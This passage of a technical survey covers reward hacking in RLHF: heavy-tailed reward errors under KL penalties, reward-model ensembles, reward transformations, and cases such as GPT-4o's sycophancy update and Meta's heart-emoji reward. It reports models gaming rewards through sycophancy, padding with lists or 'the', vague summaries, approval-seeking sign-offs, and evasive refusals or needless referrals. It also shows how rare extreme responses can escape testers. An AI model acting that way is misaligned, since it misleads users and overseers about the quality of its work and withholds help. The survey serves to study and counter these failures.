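If V and E are independent and normal, the best policy under this penalty raises the average V by Var(V)/β and the average error by Var(E)/β. When V has a standard deviation of 1, E has a standard deviation of 3, and β is 1, the average V rises by 1 point and the average error by 9. Doubling β halves both gains, so a stronger penalty limits how far training goes but doesn't change how the gain divides between true value and error.

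With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalty may not limit the gain. Suppose the starting model's reward is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above t to 10/t. It leaves relative probabilities unchanged among the responses with rewards above t, and among the rest.

| t | Chance of a reward above t | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
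|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The policy gets the same gain for almost no penalty by choosing rarer, more extreme responses. In the last row, it makes these responses 10 trillion times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 30, and it applies to one response in 100,000. If the reward were normally distributed with the same variance, raising its average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

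The general proof by Kwa and colleagues uses the same construction. Raising the chance of a reward above t to c/t increases the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/Pr(U > t)). For a heavy tail, this bound approaches 0 as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t. Since c can be any number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If V is light-tailed, the small divergence keeps the average V close to its starting level. This argument doesn't need V and E to be independent.

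Such a policy would be hard to notice. A tester who read a thousand responses from the policy in the last row would have only about a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case V might improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A light-tailed V can then rise only by a limited amount, and they argue that the policy would probably give up quality for more extreme errors.

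### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from its largest values.

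The small model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the chat model's texts because they are closer to what a real starting model would produce.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the gains in the table above require little KL divergence.

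These results suggest that the error is light-tailed too, but don't prove it, because nobody can measure V directly and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but the theory is still relevant if they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to sufficiently large values.

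In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes true performance worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not have this effect. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors do depend on true value, so that responses with a large error also tend to be bad. For reward models like these, a developer has more reason to worry about dependence than about heavy tails.

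### Tests with heavy tails, and later replies

Kwa and colleagues had to create the heavy-tailed failure artificially to observe it. In one simulation, they drew up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest V + E. V had twice the standard deviation of most of the errors. With a normally distributed error, the selected sample's V kept rising with the number of samples. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, peaking at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases.

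They also trained a small language model with PPO and a KL penalty adjusted towards a fixed target. Its reward was the sum of a reward model's score, which stood for true value, and a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, the model filled its responses with the word, and the reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

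Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tail heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly increases the influence of extreme scores. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model.

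They then replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of (π(y)/π₀(y))² over the starting model's responses. In the table above, this value rises from 9.2 to 18.4 while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, so extreme responses now carry a large penalty. With orders from 2 to 10, the judge's scores generally rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. However, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, and the experiments used the same weight for every penalty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall rather than from the way it treats large ratios.

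In another experiment, they trained a model to find nonsensical outputs that exploit a reward model's flaws, without stretching the scores. Under the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. A reward that looks light-tailed on ordinary text before training can thus become heavy-tailed once the policy finds a flaw, so a developer should keep checking the highest rewards during training.

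The KL penalty can still help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training on an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty than without it, but that the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was designed to score unfamiliar responses cautiously. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the KL penalty worked reasonably well, but that another form of regularisation did better in most settings.

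### What a bound on the error guarantees

Suppose the error always lies between −b and b. A response with a sum of t then has V = t − E, which is at least t − b. If b is 3, a score of 10 guarantees a true value of at least 7, whereas a normal error with a standard deviation of 3 gave an expected true value of 1. The guarantee holds whatever the distributions of V and E are and however the two depend on each other.

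Similarly, the policy with the highest average measured reward has an average V within 2b of the best attainable. This is because its average reward can overstate its average V by at most b, and the average reward of the policy with the highest average V can understate that V by at most b.

Developers can rarely bound the error, because they don't know V, but they can bound the measured reward. In the KL example, if the developer clips each reward at 100, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average by at most about 1.2, instead of 15. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) attributes the stability of its method to such a bound. The method replaces the reward model's raw score with the estimated probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response, which always lies between 0 and 1. Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores can also limit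 the effect of a single model's extreme error.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a saturating curve to the *average* reward instead. A policy could then reach the flat part of the curve with a few extreme responses and reduce its KL penalty by staying close to the starting model the rest of the time.

Clipping creates its own errors when the true value has a heavy tail, as Kwa and colleagues point out for the profits of a stock-trading agent.

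A bounded reward also doesn't guarantee a small error. If the true value and the measured reward both run from 0 to 1, the error can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so a policy can get a perfect score even when the true value is 0. A policy can therefore exploit a bounded reward, as in the run by Yuan and colleagues, where format and length rewards rose while accuracy fell.

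## Several reward models for one goal

A developer can guard against the errors of one reward model by training several for the same goal, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. If two estimates of helpfulness disagree, at least one is wrong, and the aggregation rule can use the disagreement as a warning about the scores. A disagreement between scores for different goals, such as a correctness check and a brevity score, may not involve an error, because both can be right about the response. The developer then has to choose between the goals.

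### Three rules for an ensemble

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining the scores r_1, ..., r_k that k reward models give one response. The first is the mean, and the second is the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

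Suppose five models score a good response and a bad one, and the fifth model overrates the bad one by 6 points.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bad | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |

The bad response scores higher under the mean, and the good one scores higher under the other two rules. More generally, if one of five models overrates a response by d points and the rest are exactly right, the mean rises by 0.2d, with no upper limit, and the minimum doesn't change. The reward under the third rule changes by 0.2d − 0.16λd². At λ = 0.5, this change is never more than 0.125 and is negative once d exceeds 2.5, so the variance penalty limits how much one faulty model can add to the reward.

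Raising a score that is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean lowers the aggregate reward. The smooth maximum in the tokamak controllers had a similar property, which was a flaw there because it penalised real improvements. In an ensemble, a score far above the others is probably a mistake, so the penalty makes sense, although it also penalises a good response that only one model scores highly. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

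If at least one model doesn't overrate the response, the lowest score is at or below the true value, so a minimum of t guarantees a true value of at least t. The heavy-tailed error of the last section exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so if five models had independent errors of this kind, all five errors would exceed x with probability 1/x¹⁵.

The guarantee fails if every model overrates the same response. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of response. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 0.03%. If the errors have a common cause, the chance can be as high as 20%, and training will push the policy toward those responses.

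Taking the minimum has a drawback even when errors are independent, because one model that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low score. If the five errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the error of the minimum 0.67. So the mean is more accurate when the models make only ordinary errors, but the minimum is safer when one of them may be badly wrong.

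### A test with a known truth

Measuring these effects requires knowing the true value of a response. Coste and colleagues followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in treating a large reward model's scores as the true values. They used this "gold" model, which had 7 billion parameters, to label the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. In half of the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human raters often disagree on about that share. Each ensemble had five models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

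They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses (up to 12,500 here) and the aggregation rule selects one. This changes which response the user gets without changing the policy. The second was PPO, run for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As n grew, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

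PPO was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in the gold score but did not prevent it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The mean also fell further behind the variance penalty under PPO than with best-of-n. With noisy labels and the largest reward models, the final PPO policies beat those from single models on 56% of prompts under the mean and 63% under the variance penalty. With best-of-n, the figures were 72% and 74%.

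With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some models overrated.

This test favoured ensembles because the labels were wrong only at random. If human raters consistently prefer longer answers to better ones, every reward model learns the same mistake. The test left out such mistakes because it treated the gold model as the truth. A high gold score also isn't evidence that a policy's answers are true. The PPO policy trained with the variance penalty scored highly, but when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, it placed Seattle-Tacoma about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 20 miles south. The policy may have been too small to have learned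 the correct location.

### Where the differences between models come from

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied how different the models in an ensemble need to be, using human preference data. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on preferences. A number called the seed controls the random choices in both stages. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

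On held-out preference data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each scored the same 64 new summaries, they ranked the same one highest only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't. A developer therefore can't tell from held-out accuracy which behaviour a reward model will favour. Similarly, in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the worst validation loss did not lead to a decline in the gold score, while some with better losses did.

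Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles of five that also differed in pretraining seed. These reward models have 3 billion parameters and were used to select the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model.

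| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Single models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Using different pretraining seeds helped under every rule, and the mean did best in every column. On dialogue, the mean of the less varied ensemble beat the minimum of the more varied one. The minimum slightly beat the mean only with the smallest models on summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1%. This fits the calculation above, since small models are more likely to make the large errors that the minimum protects against.

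The choice of seeds mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 when training on summaries with 770-million-parameter reward models. The average score from the larger reward model fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean over fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for the mean over pretraining seeds. All three scores fell with 220-million-parameter reward models.

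### Errors that every model shares

The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A separate language model, which was not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues found several causes that the ensembles did not prevent.

In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five single reward models, about half of the responses were lists. On Reddit posts, the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the post. In a third task, which rewarded news summaries for stating only what the article supports, the policies learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers. Such summaries contain few errors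 because they say little, and every reward model scored them highly.

The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but they may all extrapolate in the same direction far from it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that optimisation can push the policy into that distant region. A penalty on disagreement doesn't help there if the models agree on the wrong answer.

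The choice of rule may have affected some of these failures. The ensembles in this analysis used the mean, and only three of the five dialogue models had produced lists at that rate. If the other two rewarded lists less, using the minimum might have reduced the number of lists. It could not have helped with the short summaries, which all five models rewarded.

### A different zero for each prompt

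The minimum and the variance penalty also assume that the models' scores share a zero point. Preference training doesn't provide one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer A, whatever the two scores are. Adding any constant C to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't change the fit to the data. The constant can be different for every prompt.

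Suppose model 1 gives A and B scores of 2 and 0, and model 2 gives them 0.5 and 1. The minimums are 0.5 and 0, so A wins. Model 1 would fit the preferences equally well if both its scores for this prompt were 5 points higher, at 7 and 5. The minimums would then be model 2's scores, 0.5 and 1, so B would win. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also switches from A to B. The mean chooses A in both cases, as expected from d'Aspremont and Gevers's result for arbitrary zeros.

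When the constants are far apart, the model with the lowest constant alone determines the minimum. Subtracting a fixed number from each model's scores doesn't solve this, because the constants vary between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty, 0.01 times (r(A) + r(B))² for each pair, which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. The problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as their factuality models, because those labels fix the zero point of the scores.

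### Ensembles since 2023

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one network with several output layers, low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), and averaging the parameters of several reward models. Parameter averaging produces one model with one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work they knew of on adapters and parameter averaging covered only models with the same pretraining.

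Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) applied the minimum without any explicit reward models, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy π on preference pairs directly. The policy then implies a reward for each response y,

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

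where π₀ is the starting model and β the weight of the KL penalty. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using low-rank adapters. To deal with the unknown constant, it subtracts each policy's average implied reward for the prompt, calculated on responses from the other parts of the data. It then takes the minimum across policies.

The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, after the adjustment for the constants. Suppose those adjustments are equal, and one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 after rescaling. PEPO can sample from this distribution by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability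 equal to the response's minimum divided by that member's probability for it. The large experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs preference data covering only the responses of the good policy it is compared with, whereas the guarantees for DPO require data on every response that any policy might give. The proof assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. For 10 prompts, 10 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 35 members, but the experiments worked best with two or three. Adding more members left each one with less data, and performance fell in two of the models tested.

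DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. The better of two other methods designed to prevent such declines won 70.7% and 82.8%. Those two methods train a single policy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of using several policies. The members of each PEPO ensemble also share one pretrained model. This was the less varied design in the T5 experiments, but here the members learn from different data.

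If the members rarely agree on any response, PEPO's sampling rejects most drafts. Barla and colleagues suggest having the model answer "I do not know" after too many rejections, but leave that idea to future work.

### Staying uncertain when estimates conflict

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) developed a related idea for agents that can learn more about the goal while acting. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, they describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words infers that she strongly prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices infers that she strongly prefers cake. At least one method relies on a false assumption, but the agent can't tell which.

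Multiplying the two likelihoods, as in Bayes' rule for independent evidence, can give a confident answer that neither source supports. Suppose the sources' estimates of the value of cake are 0 and 10, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The combined estimate is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation would be the same if both estimates had been 5, so it doesn't reflect the disagreement between the sources.

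Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead keep a broad distribution over possible rewards. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates one agent optimising each of the two original rewards, mixes their behaviour in a random proportion, and infers a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions produces the distribution. The researchers prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, optimising any reward in this distribution yields at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two originals.

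A small cooking simulation shows how this differs from the other rules. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and it cannot undo any step.

| Food | First reward | Second reward | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Toast | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the mean makes cake or toast and has no reason to find out which is better. One that maximises the minimum makes pasta, which neither source ranks first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect an agent using MIRD to make dough and stop, since both sources favour something made from dough. A variant of MIRD allows each source to be wrong about a different food, in which case pasta might be the best choice, so the agent keeps the flour. An agent that trusts what its sources agree on can do more now, but loses more if both are wrong.

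Waiting to score a response helps only if more information will arrive. Coste and colleagues collected all their preference data before training the policy, so their rules for combining reward models had to score every response without new data. They leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept collecting preferences and retraining the reward models.

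## Helpfulness, harmlessness and user approval in chat assistants

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

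OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with many reward sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The choice and weighting of these sources shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a source based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward source, which had been limiting sycophancy.

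OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and did not publish the weights, the scales or the aggregation rule, so outsiders can't work out how much the new source dominated. If the rule was a weighted sum, the primary source could have lost influence without any cut in its weight. In an invented example, the primary source and one other source are independent, each with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the primary source accounts for half of the variance in the sum. Adding a third independent source with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 reduces that share to one sixth, even though a point on the primary source still adds a point to the aggregate reward.

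Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's evaluations, and users liked it in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new source rewarded, so a more agreeable model could do well on that measure without giving better answers.

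### Later accounts from laboratories

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. One scored helpfulness, one scored safety, and one estimated the probability that a user would show approval by reacting to a response with a heart emoji. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages. In every run, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

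In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's results, although its introduction says that the models maintained helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both weights.

Part of the conflict came from the new source. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers tried to filter these cases from its training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety source to counteract the bias. Users also often send a heart as a warm goodbye, so under strong optimisation the policy learned to close its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

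This happened even though the reward model had predicted user behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. Those versions had not been trained to raise the score, so the correlation was little evidence of what would happen once a policy was trained to raise it.

In this experiment, each reward model scored only the responses to its own set of prompts, so no response received a sum of all three scores. The weights set how strongly each task influenced the shared policy. The three rewards therefore competed much as the Atari games did when they shared one network.

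OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures, starting with GPT-5.1, to a reward designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

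OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

OpenAI doesn't claim that the Nerdy reward outweighed the other reward sources, and goblins may have become more common even if it didn't. A correctness or safety check would presumably give an answer the same score with or without a goblin. When the other sources score two answers equally, even a source with a small weight decides which one ranks higher.

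In *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, giving either consistency or usefulness four times the weight of the other adjustable scores made training unstable and worsened the final results.

### Llama 2's switch

In 2023, Meta avoided adding safety and helpfulness together at all. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the final stage of training used only one of the two scores for each response:

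R = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Under this rule, high helpfulness can't compensate for a safety score below 0.15. But the switch can penalise an improvement in safety. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 earns a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward falls to 0.05.

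The threshold identified 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set. On untagged prompts, the reward for unsafe responses like the 45% it missed would depend only on helpfulness.

The developers then applied the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, and standardised the results. The reward used in training therefore had no fixed bounds, although both original scores did.

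### Adding log-probabilities instead of scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept the sum but transformed each score first. Their aggregate reward is

u = log σ(r_1 − r_1^ref) + ... + log σ(r_K − r_K^ref)

where σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model and r_i^ref is the score of a reference response on source i.

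This formula is the logarithm of the probability that a response is "good" on every source, if the judgements on different sources are independent for a given prompt and response. A response is good on source i if people would prefer it to the reference response, which has probability p_i = σ(r_i − r_i^ref). The probability that it is good on all K sources is then p_1 × ... × p_K, and the logarithm of this product is log p_1 + ... + log p_K = u.

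The logarithm also suits training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. When β is 1, exp(u) is just the probability that the response is good on every source. By Bayes' rule, the best policy is then the starting model's own distribution of responses, restricted to those that are good on every source. A smaller β favours such responses more strongly.

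Suppose response A scores 6 points above the reference on helpfulness and 2 points below it on harmlessness, while response B scores 1.5 points above it on both. The raw sum is 4 for A and 3 for B. A's probability of being good is 0.998 on helpfulness and 0.119 on harmlessness, while B's is 0.818 on both. The transformed sum, which adds the logarithms of these probabilities, is −2.13 for A and −0.40 for B. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and β is 1, training on the raw sum makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, while training on the transformed sum makes B 5.6 times as likely as A.

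The independence assumption can fail, because a person who finds medical advice dangerous may also find it unhelpful for that reason. In this example, though, B has the higher chance of being good on both sources however the two are related. That chance can't exceed the lower of the two probabilities, so it is at most 0.119 for A. It also can't be lower than p_1 + p_2 − 1, which is 0.635 for B.

### Where a source stops mattering

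The marginal effect of a source under this rule is 1 − σ(r_i − r_i^ref). It is close to 1 when the source's reward is far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, 0.12 at 2 points above and 0.002 at 6 points above. For response A, a small gain in harmlessness therefore raises the combined reward about 350 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the flattening with two responses that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart, so the tenfold increase would mostly reflect noise.

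The transformed sum has no weights, so the reference values determine how much each source counts. Lowering a source's reference makes that source saturate sooner, which gives the others more influence on training. If the developer instead raises the helpfulness reference by 5 points in the example, A's adjusted scores become 1 and −2, and B's become −3.5 and 1.5. The transformed sums are then −2.44 for A and −3.73 for B, so A wins. The winner changes once the reference rises by more than about 3.35 points. Changing the reference would not affect how a raw sum ranks the two responses.

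A developer therefore needs a reference that represents an acceptable response. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so there they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's helpfulness scores for each prompt. They trained the estimator on 64 sampled responses per prompt.

The reference must vary between prompts because preference data doesn't determine each prompt's zero point, as with the ensembles of reward models. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid improved results only when combined with a separate reference for each prompt. With a fixed reference of 0, it gave worse results than raw scores. Subtracting each prompt's reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

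### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. The preference data, from Anthropic, contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the raw sum, they tried nine weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported the best. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

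The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers only selected the best of up to 191 sampled responses. This was also true when the policy stayed close to the starting model and had little chance to exploit reward-model errors. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the transformed sum's preference for responses that do well on both rewards. When the policy moved further away, performance under the raw sum declined and the gap became much larger.

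The policy trained on the raw sum often produced responses with one score far above the other, while the policy trained on the transformed sum tended to produce responses with similar scores. In experiments with only one of the two rewards, the transformation also reduced two known shortcuts. Compared with policies trained on transformed scores, those trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote more lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores more often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

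The definition of a win somewhat favours the transformation, because it requires good results on both sources and does not reward an outstanding score on one. This standard is reasonable for a safe assistant, but a developer who accepts some trade-offs would measure a smaller advantage. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors.

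### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, designed another transformation around a threshold. They drew on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the value of a good such as bread. The first loaf is worth an enormous amount to a starving person, and each further loaf is worth less, until another one adds almost nothing. For a score r, their transformed score is

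T(r) = b(r − t), if r ≤ t

T(r) = ((r − t + 1)^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c), if r > t

where t is the threshold for an acceptable score, b sets the penalty below it, and c sets how quickly the gains diminish above it. When c is 1, the second line becomes log(r − t + 1).

The settings t = 0, b = 2 and c = 1 came from a search over a small set of values. With them, a score of −2 becomes −4 and a score of 6 becomes 1.95. The slope is 2 below the threshold, 1 just above it and 1/7 at a score of 6. Despite the comparison with starvation, the penalty for very low scores is a straight line, so losing another point lowers the result by 2 whether the score is −1 or −100. At c = 1, the curve rises slowly but has no upper bound. With c above 1, it levels off at 1/(c − 1).

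The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and transformed only the harmlessness score. A larger Gemma model judged the resulting model's responses against those of a baseline trained on the plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the results, with ties left out of the win rates.

| Settings | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
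|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, c = 1 (chosen) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| b = 1, c = 1 (no extra penalty) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| b = 2, c = 0 (no flattening) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The chosen version won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%, and the rest, more than half, were ties. Removing the flattening above the threshold lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness, so the flattening mainly shifted the balance between the two.

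Removing the extra penalty by setting b = 1 had a much larger effect. The model became so evasive that it almost always lost on helpfulness. This is puzzling because setting b = 1 weakens the reward for harmlessness below the threshold and leaves it unchanged above, which should make a model less evasive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the evasiveness but don't explain it. Differences between training runs might be the cause. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are no larger than one would expect from sampling 2,000 test prompts, so they may not include those differences.

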